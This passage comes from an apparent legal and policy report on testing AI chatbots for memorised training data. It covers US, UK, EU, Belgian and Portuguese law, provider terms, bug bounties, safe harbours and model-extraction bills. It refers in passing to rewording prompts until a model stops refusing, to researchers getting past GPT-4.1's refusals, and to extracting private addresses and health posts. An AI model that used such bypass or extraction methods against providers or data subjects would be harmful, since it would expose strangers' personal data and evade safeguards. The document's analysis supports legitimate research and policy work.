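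The DOJ's charging policy does not stop a provider from suing. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* makes this point about security researchers generally, and a well-intentioned tester is probably more likely to be sued than prosecuted. To sue under the CFAA, a company normally has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said that the act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm, such as the corruption of files, which a memorisation test does not cause.

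But courts disagree about how strictly to apply this. In *Moxie v. Nielsen*, a group of pest-control companies alleged that a competitor had bribed their sales representatives to hand over password-protected sales data. The appeal court took the wider view of loss, and *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* expects its decision to carry significant weight. On a wide view, a provider could reach the threshold by counting the staff time it spends investigating a burst of strange queries, but it would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised.

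### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

US copyright law also forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The rule is in section 1201, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Circumventing includes avoiding, bypassing or deactivating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Congress had in mind measures such as the encryption on DVDs.

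Two recent rulings address what may count as such a measure. In December 2025, a New York judge hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI considered robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs not to visit certain pages. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports the judge's conclusion that ignoring the file is not circumvention. The file does not block programs that ignore it.

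Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a case about a stronger barrier. The forum company Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a data-collection tool, and Perplexity for bypassing the tests on Google's search results that distinguish people from programs. The court largely refused to dismiss the claims. It found that these systems can be access controls even though any human visitor can see the same posts. This was an early ruling, based on Reddit's allegations, not on evidence.

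A model's refusal is more of an obstacle than robots.txt, and an output filter, like the systems in the Reddit case, automatically withholds particular material. So a tester who gets round a filter and receives a page of a novel faces more legal risk under section 1201 than the narrow reading of the CFAA would suggest. But section 1201 concerns the authority of the copyright owner, and the provider does not own the copyright in the novel. A tester who is the novelist, or has the novelist's permission, seems to have the necessary authority. The provider could answer that the filter also protects its own copyrighted software, but reading a reply does not give the tester access to the software's code.

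Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from section 1201. One exemption covers good-faith security research, and the Justice Department took its definition of such research from the Copyright Office's work on the exemption. It applies to software on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on somebody else's computer if its owner or operator agrees. For a chatbot on the provider's machines, the researcher again needs the provider's agreement.

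In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for a new exemption from section 1201 for studies of generative AI, including bias and harmful outputs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office has to consult, supported an exemption. The Copyright Office advised against it, and the Librarian followed that advice. The office accepted that such research matters but found that the researchers' difficulties, such as losing their accounts, came mainly from the companies' control over their own services. An exemption would not have forced any company to restore an account.

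That reasoning is sound for a tester locked out by a provider, who has no use for a right to circumvent. It is weaker for a researcher who still has an account and worries about being sued, whom NTIA's advice would have helped. The refusal leaves the law as it was and is not a finding that memorisation tests violate section 1201. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

### When many permitted queries become an improper act

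Each query in an extraction test may be harmless on its own. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeal court considered whether a very large number of such queries can still be wrongful. Compulife ran a database of life insurance prices, and anyone could get quotes from it one at a time on a public website. A hacker working for competitors used a program to collect millions of quotes.

The claim was for theft of a trade secret, which is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Acquiring a trade secret is unlawful only if it is done by "improper means". As Bush and Gray explain, the court held that the program's collection could be improper even though it used ordinary web commands, because it took "an otherwise infeasible amount of data". Each price was public, but the database as a whole could be secret, since no human visitor could have copied it by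 hand. Means can be improper without breaking any other law. In 2024, the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated the secret.

Bush and Gray argue that using prompts to trick a chatbot into revealing hidden instructions is probably improper means, though they concede that no court has definitively decided the point. They rely partly on a 1970 case in which photographers took pictures of an unfinished chemical factory from an aeroplane. The flight broke no law, but the court thought it unreasonable to expect the owner to put a roof over a building site. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, because its provider chooses what to put into the model and how to filter its replies. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, which means taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works, but Bush and Gray think that deceptive prompts fall outside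 this exception.

For most memorisation tests, the claim would fail earlier because the text being extracted, such as a published novel or a post on a public forum, is not the provider's secret. Post-training data can be secret, however. If somebody repeated the experiment by Barbero and colleagues on a commercial system instead of an open model, it would look much more like the conduct in *Compulife*, particularly if a competitor ran it.

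The decision in *Compulife* depended on how much the program took. A tester who sends the opening of one post 100,000 times to measure a small probability obtains at most one post, while someone who sends 100,000 different prompts may obtain thousands of different texts. The two could look the same in the provider's traffic records, so a tester would be wise to keep a record of the prompts and discard text the test does not need.

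### Britain, Belgium and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 in some ways fits extraction better than the CFAA does. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. "Access" includes having data output from the computer that holds it, for example on a screen. If a court accepts that the weights hold a memorised text, outputting that text in a chatbot's reply could therefore count as access to it.

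Access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to "access of the kind in question" from whoever is entitled to control it. A provider could therefore argue that it consented to conversation but not to the model reciting its training data. The tester could reply that a customer who asks a chatbot a question has consent to receive the answer. The requirement that the person know the access is unauthorised also helps someone who came across a memorised address by accident, but is much less help to someone who obtained it after a series of refusals.

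The act as passed has no defence for research in the public interest, and security firms have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Re-identifying people from anonymised data is a separate offence under British data protection law.

Belgium and Portugal already protect researchers by statute. Belgium introduced its rules in 2023 and moved them into its cybersecurity act of 2024. Under the Belgian rules, researchers may look for vulnerabilities without the owner's prior consent if they do not intend to defraud or harm and do no more than is necessary to confirm the problem. They must promptly report any vulnerability they find to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and may not publish it without the centre's agreement.

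Portugal added a similar defence to its cybercrime law in December 2025, with conditions that are stricter in some respects. The researcher may earn no more than normal professional pay from the work, and may not process personal data unlawfully or use certain techniques, including phishing and social engineering. Once the vulnerability is fixed, the researcher has ten days to delete any data obtained.

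Neither law mentions a model's outputs, so the answer depends on what counts as a "vulnerability". Both laws implement a European Union directive that defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law counts harm to "other persons", as well as to the system and its users, as part of such a threat. A chatbot that reveals people's addresses under certain prompts therefore plausibly has such a flaw. The case is harder to make for a chatbot that recites a novel, because the harm is to the author's copyright rather than to anyone's security.

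The conditions are written for flaws that somebody can repair, such as a badly configured server. A provider may be unable to remove a memorised text without retraining the model. Portugal's ten-day period might then never begin, and the tester could keep the woman's address indefinitely without breaking that rule. Belgium's limit on publication would be awkward for academics. A provider might also argue that a deceptive prompt is social engineering, although that term normally means deceiving people. Each defence works only against prosecution in its own country, and the provider's computers may be in another.

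### Downloaded weights

Most of these difficulties disappear when testers run a published model on their own machines, because they are entitled to use the computer. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* finds it a stretch to call it hacking when someone fine-tunes such a model to remove its refusals, too, because the provider has already handed over the whole model. *Compulife* also has little bearing here, since the provider can't expect to keep secret what it has published, and the queries burden nobody else, however many there are.

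This depends on the provider having released the weights. Copying them from a company's server without permission raises a CFAA problem even before the model is prompted. A published model may come with a licence that restricts its use, but breaching a licence is normally a civil matter. If the tester rents the computer, the rental company's rules apply as well.

Computer-misuse law therefore applies least to the tests that can extract the most. Cooper and colleagues could measure the probability of every passage in *Harry Potter* without sending a query to Meta, whereas a customer who gets a chatbot to output one page may have to argue about whether their access was authorised. Computer-misuse law mostly leaves it to other rules to protect the interests of the people whose text is extracted.

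## What a provider's permission covers

A chatbot provider's terms of service already give every customer one kind of permission. Breaking those terms alone is unlikely to be a federal crime in the United States, but the provider can close the customer's account or sue for breach of contract. Bug-bounty rules and safe harbours can widen the permission. In a few situations, the law also requires a provider to give access to evaluators it did not choose.

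### Which clauses a memorisation test would breach

Terms of service seldom mention memorised text. The clauses that matter deal with automated use, reverse engineering, safeguards and other people's rights.

OpenAI forbids users to extract data or output "automatically or programmatically", or to try to discover the underlying components of its services, including its models. Its *Education Terms* also rule out circumventing rate limits, bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" and using output to develop competing models. Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain much the same list. A tester who writes a script that sends the opening of a novel through the chat website 230 times and saves the replies therefore breaches the ban on automated extraction.

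Business customers have a different contract. OpenAI's *Business Terms* ban extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs" (programming interfaces). The APIs exist for automated queries, so sending the same 230 requests through them is probably allowed. Anthropic likewise exempts people who use an API key from its ban on automated access.

Applied to common steps in a test, the two companies' clauses come out roughly like this:

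| What the tester does | Clause at issue | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Types a novel's opening into the chat window once | Infringing other people's rights | Doubtful |
| Has a script send it 230 times through the chat website | Automated extraction or access | Yes |
| Sends the same 230 queries through the programming interface | Automated extraction or access | Probably not |
| Rewords a prompt until the model stops refusing | Bypassing safety mitigations (OpenAI) | Probably |
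| Spreads queries over several accounts to stay under a limit | Circumventing rate limits (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Works out from the replies that the weights store a text | Reverse engineering | Arguable |
| Trains a model on the replies | Developing competing models | Yes, if the model competes |

Anthropic's users may not violate anyone's intellectual property or privacy rights. This clause is awkward to apply to a tester who sends random prompts. Whether the tester breaches it may depend on luck, since they can't know whether the next reply will be a recipe or a stranger's address, and the provider's model produces the address.

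The ban on reverse engineering is also hard to apply. A memorisation test shows that the model's weights make one text very probable, but it doesn't reveal the weights themselves or the source code. OpenAI could argue that the tester is discovering something about its model, while the tester could argue that they are reading the product's output. Both companies apply the ban only where the law allows it. In the European Union, a lawful user of a computer program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't remove that right. It is unsettled whether the right covers someone who only queries a model over the internet.

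Google's general terms of May 2024 are more direct, banning jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards) and adversarial prompting except within Google's own safety and bug-testing programmes. Google has also forbidden developers using its Gemini interface from extracting the service's underlying data. This comes closer to naming a memorisation test than the clauses above. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 barred users from circumventing safeguards unless they had xAI's permission or belonged to an official red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent.

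Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 under a licence, dated July 2024, that ends if the user sues Meta claiming that the model or its outputs infringe the user's rights. A novelist who tests the model for her own book could therefore lose the licence on the day she files such a claim.

### What bug bounties pay for

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its systems and usually promises not to sue those who follow the rules. A bug bounty is much closer to the written authorisation of a penetration test than ordinary terms of service are, because the company invites the attack and sets its scope.

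Google's criteria for AI bug reports, published in October 2023, covered some training-data extraction. A report qualified if the attack reconstructed training examples word for word and those examples contained sensitive information, such as an unpublished medical record. Recovering text that was public or not sensitive, such as a page of a published novel, did not qualify. The forum post by Marsh Heron, the invented patient with Huntington's disease, is both public and highly sensitive, so it is unclear under the criteria whether extracting it would have qualified.

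The criteria also called this attack "membership inference", which is not what the term usually means. A tester who had convincing evidence that Marsh Heron's post was in the training data, but could not make the model write it, would not have met the requirement of a word-for-word reconstruction.

Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. It rewards attacks that leak sensitive data, but excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes, which Google wants users to report through the product. A model's output of a memorised address could fall into either category, so it makes sense for a tester to ask Google before starting.

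Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities lists membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of training data as separate ways of disclosing information. Testers can use it to see how Microsoft would grade a finding, but each Microsoft bounty has its own scope, and the classification doesn't authorise an attack on a product outside that scope.

When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded the content of prompts and replies unless that content had a further, verifiable effect on security. It invites researchers to report vulnerabilities and refers them to the bounty's page for the rules.

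Even when memorised text is in scope, a tester has to know how much of it to collect, and ordinary security rules keep this to a minimum. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only actions "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists and prohibits researchers from exfiltrating data. IBM's stricter policy requires researchers to stop as soon as they encounter personal data or anyone's proprietary information, and it doesn't authorise any test that exfiltrates data.

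Those rules suit a badly configured database, where one leaked customer record is enough to prove the flaw and collecting more would only do more harm. A memorised address, however, proves only that the model stores that one address. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, and the quantity was a large part of the finding. Under IBM's rule, they would have had to stop at the first private phone number. A bounty on memorisation would make more sense if it limited how much text testers keep rather than how many queries they send, since software can check a reply and then discard it.

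### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour protects testers who meet stated conditions, whether or not the company pays for their reports. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Their Stanford HAI policy brief of February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, says that none of the seven comprehensively protected outside research. It adds that companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending people who report flaws.

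Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close researchers' accounts for such work. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet the researchers, to keep ordinary abusers from claiming this protection. They also wanted a fair way to appeal suspensions.

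A provider's promise not to sue is of little use if the tester loses access to the model. Suppose the provider's monitoring software closes any account that sends 500 unusual prompts in an hour. A tester who needs 100,000 samples to estimate a small probability would be locked out before finishing. The US Copyright Office made a similar point when it advised against an exemption for AI research. Only the provider can grant a technical safe harbour, which protects the tester's access.

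Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implicit threat of a ban is enough to deter independent work. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that it deters less established researchers more, because they worry about losing their accounts and also about future jobs at the companies they test. This deterrent effect is plausible but hard to measure, because measuring it would mean counting studies that were never done.

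### HackerOne's commitments and their limits

The legal half of the proposal has made more progress. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, already had a standard safe harbour for ordinary security research. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a second one for AI research, and its documentation cites the work of Klyman, Longpre and their colleagues among the recommendations it follows. An organisation that adopts the AI safe harbour makes these commitments:

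| Commitment | What the tester gains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| To treat good-faith AI research as authorised | An answer to the charge of unauthorised access | Whether the system tested is in the organisation's scope |
| To refrain from legal action | Protection from a suit by the organisation | Suits by other people, and prosecution |
| To grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service | Freedom from clauses that would forbid the research | How far "limited" goes, and whether the account stays open |
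| To support the researcher if third parties bring claims over authorised research | An ally who can confirm that the work was authorised | Who pays for lawyers or damages |

HackerOne's newer safe harbour suits memorisation tests fairly well. It lists unintended outputs and safety bypasses among the things researchers may probe, and a chatbot that recites a patient's post is producing an unintended output. The older safe harbour covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", so the newer one better suits a tester who wants to measure how much of a novel a model has memorised. HackerOne's chief lawyer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the company wanted something broader because the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

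HackerOne also thinks a good safe harbour should apply by default to all good-faith research that the tester discloses responsibly, without requiring the tester to accept extra conditions. It thinks the organisation should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and that the two sides should look to common practice in security research if they disagree. The organisation also should not be allowed to withdraw the protection afterwards, which matters most to a tester whose results embarrass the provider.

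The framework binds only organisations that adopt it. HackerOne enables its traditional safe harbour by default for new programmes, but each organisation has to switch on the AI version. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has switched it on. A tester can check for the badge on the organisation's HackerOne page.

Adoption doesn't change a programme's scope either. A company could display the badge and list only its website as open to testing, which would leave its chatbot off limits.

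The protection is also limited to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a clinic adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, it can authorise tests of its own software, its instructions to the model and its document database. It can't consent on OpenAI's behalf to a memorisation test, which targets OpenAI's weights. In NIST's guide to security testing, Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to get written agreement from any second owner, and that advice makes sense here too.

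A provider also cannot waive the rights of Marsh Heron or a novelist, because neither is a party to the promise. GitHub, which hosts software projects, deals with a similar problem in its bug bounty programme. It gives an affected third party substantive details of a report only after that party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher. This works when the third party is another software company that wants to fix a bug. It would be odd to ask the same of a woman whose diagnosis a model has just revealed, since she would have to give up a possible claim before learning what had happened.

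### Evaluators whom the provider cannot refuse

Some testers don't need the provider's consent. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, the kind that underlies most chatbots. It may do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, or to check whether the provider complies with the act when the provider's documents are not enough to establish this. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint outside experts, who must be independent of any AI provider. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

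The article doesn't mention memorisation. But the act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and evaluators can check a provider's claim that its safeguards stop a model from reproducing protected books. If the paperwork left real doubt, the Commission could reasonably argue for ordering an extraction test. It would be much harder to present one woman's leaked address as a systemic risk. Data-protection authorities have separate powers for such cases.

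Article 92 gives access to the Commission and its experts, but not to a journalist or novelist who wants to run the same test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, widens outside access a little. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

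The same chapter contains the sort of promise Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories will not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow the provider's disclosure procedure and not use their findings to make threats. If they find users' confidential data, they may collect only what they need, must not spread it and must delete it as soon as the law allows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

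The chapter's drawback for memorisation research is that it concentrates on risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise safeguards against infringing output but make no comparable promise to outside testers. An evaluator given access to test for biological weapons risks would still need to agree a wider scope with the provider before testing the same model for memorised novels.

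The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to the models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release. Providers that failed to do so would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The agency would also run a test-bed where qualified independent experts could examine unreleased models, but it could restrict what they publish to protect classified or proprietary information.

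This would be the deepest access any outsider has to a closed model. With the weights, an expert could compute the probability of every passage in a book, as Cooper and colleagues did for Llama. But the bill defines frontier models by the serious risks they pose to national security, the economy or public health and safety, so the evaluators would have little reason to test for memorised novels. Restrictions on proprietary information could also stop an expert from publishing the results of a memorisation test.

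Another part of Warner's bill is more useful for ordinary memorisation tests. It would set up a voluntary system, open to academics and civil society groups, for reporting AI incidents to NIST. The bill's definition of a security vulnerability includes "privacy-based attacks" and refers to NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, which covers training-data extraction. A researcher who made a model reveal private addresses could then report it to NIST as well as to the provider.

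The FRONTIER Act would instead require companies that train frontier models to submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Neither bill is law.

### Bills against copying a model

Two other bills deal with model extraction, or copying a model's abilities through its outputs. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a U.S. House bill, is a response to reports that Chinese companies have copied American models this way.

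Its definition of a "model extraction attack" has two parts. Somebody must extract the capabilities of a closed model without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person must also do one of the following:

- get round the owner's technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials; or
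- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5252, uses almost the same words.

An ordinary memorisation audit falls outside this definition, even if it breaks the provider's terms. When Ahmed and colleagues got past GPT-4.1's refusals, they arguably circumvented a technical control, which would meet a condition in the second part of the definition. Their audit still fails the first part, because they sought the text of particular books to measure what the system had stored, not to extract its ability to write or reason or to train a competitor.

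The experiment by Barbero and colleagues, who trained a model on the post-training data they had extracted, is a harder case. If a team in Paris repeated the experiment on a closed American model without permission, it would fit the definition almost exactly, even though the purpose would be to learn how much the model leaks. Both bills exclude training that the owner's terms or express permission allow, but neither has an exception for research the owner has not approved.

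A plain audit could also run into trouble because the House bill lets officials infer its purpose from all the circumstances. These include the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule.

A university in Zurich might want to estimate how often a closed model reproduces each of 100 passages. At 100,000 samples per passage, the study needs ten million queries, which the university spreads over several accounts to finish in time. Another group there happens to be training its own language model. The volume of queries, the use of several accounts and the timing could all make the study look like an attempt to collect training data for that model.

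The inference covers only purpose, so officials would still have to establish that the university extracted capabilities. The university's prompts would be evidence against this, because training a model requires varied questions, and a hundred thousand copies of the same opening sentence are nearly useless for that. The university should keep dated copies of its prompts and study plan, even if it deletes the replies.

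Much of the evidence would probably come from the provider, though. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) expects the government to rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification. For Chinese laboratories, this raises a general concern about due process. In a memorisation audit, the provider also has a conflict of interest, because the traffic it reports as suspicious might have revealed its own copying of books.

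Both bills are aimed at foreigners, so they would not penalise an American novelist who tests a chatbot. The Senate version also treats anyone located in the United States as a US person. Neither bill is limited to China and Russia. Carrying out a model extraction attack is enough to make any foreign person a target, so the team in Paris and the university in Zurich could both be targeted.

The government would publish a list of attackers. Under the House bill, officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. The Senate bill would make both measures mandatory, although the president could issue a waiver in the national interest.

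Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the House's discretionary approach because the United States can bargain with a sanction that it hasn't yet imposed. Discretion would also protect testers, since an official who realised that a listed university had been running an audit could decline to sanction it. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's penalties to affect very few additional people or organisations, so the chance that a genuine auditor is sanctioned is probably small. The risk may still put off universities abroad, because their lawyers will look at the definition before the estimate.

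Maldonado, who supports the House bill, would narrow it. She thinks federal sanctions shouldn't depend on terms of service, because these are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. She would base the offence on intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction of capabilities, and would add explicit safe harbours for academic research and security testing. These changes would remove most of the danger to memorisation audits without helping a company that copies models through thousands of fake accounts.

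Another proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would leave the definition of distillation attacks to NIST and industry, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports. The standards would be voluntary. If providers help to write the definition, people who test providers have good reason to ask to take part too.

As of early December 2026, neither model-extraction bill has become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none in April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, tried to attach it to a larger bill through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which uses the same definition. S. 5252 went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August, and the official record lists no action since.

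The annual defence bill was the most likely route to passage. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named three export-control measures that congressional leaders had agreed to include in it, and neither of these two bills was among them. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

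### Should providers choose their testers?

Without a legal right of access, most outsiders depend on the provider to select them. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets applicants to its network of outside red-teamers. The company commissions each test and decides who takes part, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

Providers have good reasons to want this control. A successful memorisation test gives the tester private addresses and copyrighted text, so it is sensible for the provider to know who will hold them. Vetting also helps a provider distinguish an audit from an attack or from a competitor copying its model. And a provider can safely give a tester it trusts far more than chat access, such as token probabilities, a model without filters or a search of the training data.

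That last kind of help can make a study much better. Without it, the researchers in the GPT-2 experiment would have had to rely on web searches alone, but OpenAI provided it.

The main argument against letting providers choose who tests their models and how is that memorisation tests can produce evidence against them. Authors are suing several providers over their books, and a long passage recited by a model would help their case. A provider facing such a suit can get reassuring results without corrupting anyone, through choices that would each look reasonable alone: picking testers who are interested in other risks, limiting the scope to a model with its filters on, or allowing too few queries for rare passages to appear.

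Published work supports the same conclusion. Several of the researchers who got ChatGPT to emit its training data worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, and OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen them to test its model. Outside researchers also extracted whole books from four production systems. Providers may have found similar results internally, but the public learned of them because researchers ran tests without waiting to be invited.

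Openness to every self-declared researcher would also admit people who want the addresses a model has memorised, and a provider can't tell from its logs what a tester intends. The technical safe harbour addresses this problem better than either side's preferred arrangement, because a university or public body could vet testers and vouch for them. The provider would still set conditions on security, disclosure and the handling of personal data, but it would not decide who may test its model for memorised data. The vetting body would need money and lawyers, and it would have to refuse some people. Providers would also have to agree not to close the accounts of testers it vouches for, which few will do voluntarily while the results can expose them to lawsuits.

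## Personal data that a test brings out

A provider can't consent on behalf of the people in its training data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a free, specific and informed choice by the data subject. For the forum post about a genetic test, the data subject is Marsh Heron, the invented patient who wrote it. The provider usually can't pass on consent from her either, because companies that collect text from the web generally rely on a different legal ground for training.

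Testers can sometimes get proper consent, for example when volunteers ask them to look for the volunteers' own addresses. In an open-ended test, testers cannot ask the people concerned in advance. The GDPR allows people to handle personal data without consent in some circumstances, but whoever does so takes on duties towards the data subject.

### What recent tests collected

Very simple prompts can produce a lot of personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent the open model GPT-J-6B 5,000 prompts that contained only a blank email header. The replies contained an average of 374 different addresses over three runs, or about one for every 13 prompts, all from the Enron emails in the model's training data. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed, and a US regulator made its internal emails public.

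The researchers counted an address only if they found it in the training data. A model continuing the words "please send an email to" nearly always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists. GPT-J-6B dates from 2021 and simply continues text, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current chatbot leaks addresses. Many of the Enron addresses presumably stopped working long ago.

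Other tests start from a list of real people's details, so they involve personal data even if the model reveals nothing. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) collected 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from a public training dataset and tried to make open models produce them. It tested two kinds of attacker, one who has some of the training text and one who knows little more than a person's name.

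Checking the results can expose people further, because searching for a private person's phone number gives it to another company. *Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3* (2025) extracted contact details from a small Llama model and searched for them on Google to confirm that the model had memorised them. This is weak evidence, since a search result shows that the details exist but not that the model trained on them. One of the paper's two published examples includes a bank's postal address, which isn't personal data.

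### How a tester becomes responsible for a stranger's data

Suppose a researcher at a university in Vienna sends a chatbot the first sentence of Marsh Heron's post. The chatbot completes the post, and the researcher saves the reply, which contains Marsh Heron's username, age, job, town and test result.

The reply is probably personal data even though it doesn't include her name. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a person is identifiable if somebody can distinguish them from others in a given context and so treat them differently. In one of its examples, only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, and that description is enough to identify them. The reply probably identifies her in the same way,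 because few 34-year-old teachers in a small town are likely to have just had this test.

The same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. An ordinary web search counts as such a means, and the EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would run one. A contractual ban on identifying people doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so the researcher can't make the model's reply anonymous just by promising the provider not to look up the person it describes.

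A false reply can be personal data too. If the chatbot attributes the diagnosis to another real teacher, the researcher holds a damaging statement about someone who may never have visited the forum.

The next step is to decide who is responsible. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and processing includes collecting, storing and consulting it. In the Vienna case the university is normally the controller, because its researcher chose the purpose, the prompts and what to save. If a provider hires a firm to run a test on its instructions, the provider is the controller and the firm is a processor, with fewer duties. So the provider's contract can change who is responsible to Marsh Heron, but it can't supply her consent. A bug bounty hunter is harder to classify, but is probably a controller, because the hunter picks the prompts even though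 the provider sets the scope.

The GDPR covers testers established in the EU and some outside it, for instance those who monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. It does not apply to somebody who asks a chatbot about their own address for purely private reasons.

### Finding a lawful basis

A controller needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. Without consent, a private tester would most likely rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains these conditions for companies that develop or use AI models, but they apply to a tester in the same way.

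The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. Finding out whether a popular chatbot reveals people's diagnoses should qualify easily.

The processing also has to be necessary, which means that a less intrusive method would not work. A careless test is most likely to fail this requirement. If the tester could answer the question with invented texts, volunteers or a simple count of matches, there is no need to save strangers' posts.

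Finally, the data subject's interests must not outweigh the tester's. The EDPB considers, among other things, how sensitive the data is and what people could reasonably expect. Marsh Heron probably wouldn't expect a university to hold her post, but she might be worse off if nobody found out that a chatbot was showing it to strangers. A tester who deletes the post after recording the match has a much better case than one who keeps it. Public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a public university may have to rely instead on its legal task of doing research.

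### Health data and the research rules

A lawful basis isn't enough to process someone's diagnosis, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on data collected in bulk. Under that judgment, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition if the collector can't separate the sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection. If a tester automatically saves 10,000 replies and one contains a post about a genetic test, the prohibition could therefore cover all of them.

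One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In the same judgment, the court asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to everyone. Marsh Heron chose to write on a public forum, which supports applying the exception. But she used a username and is hiding the result from her employer, so relying on the exception would be risky.

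Another exception covers scientific research, but it needs a basis in EU or national law. National laws differ, so the same test could be lawful in one member state but not in another.

These rules are a burden for testers whose random prompts happen to bring out a diagnosis. In a 2019 case about Google, the court applied the prohibition to a search engine only after a person had objected to a result. Testers could ask for similar treatment, but the comparison is imperfect because some memorisation tests set out to find private information, which a search engine doesn't do.

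Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for research, such as collecting as little data as possible and replacing names with codes where the research allows. The article isn't a lawful basis in itself. Researchers who comply with the safeguards may keep data for longer and can refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the research. National law can also limit people's rights to see or correct the data.

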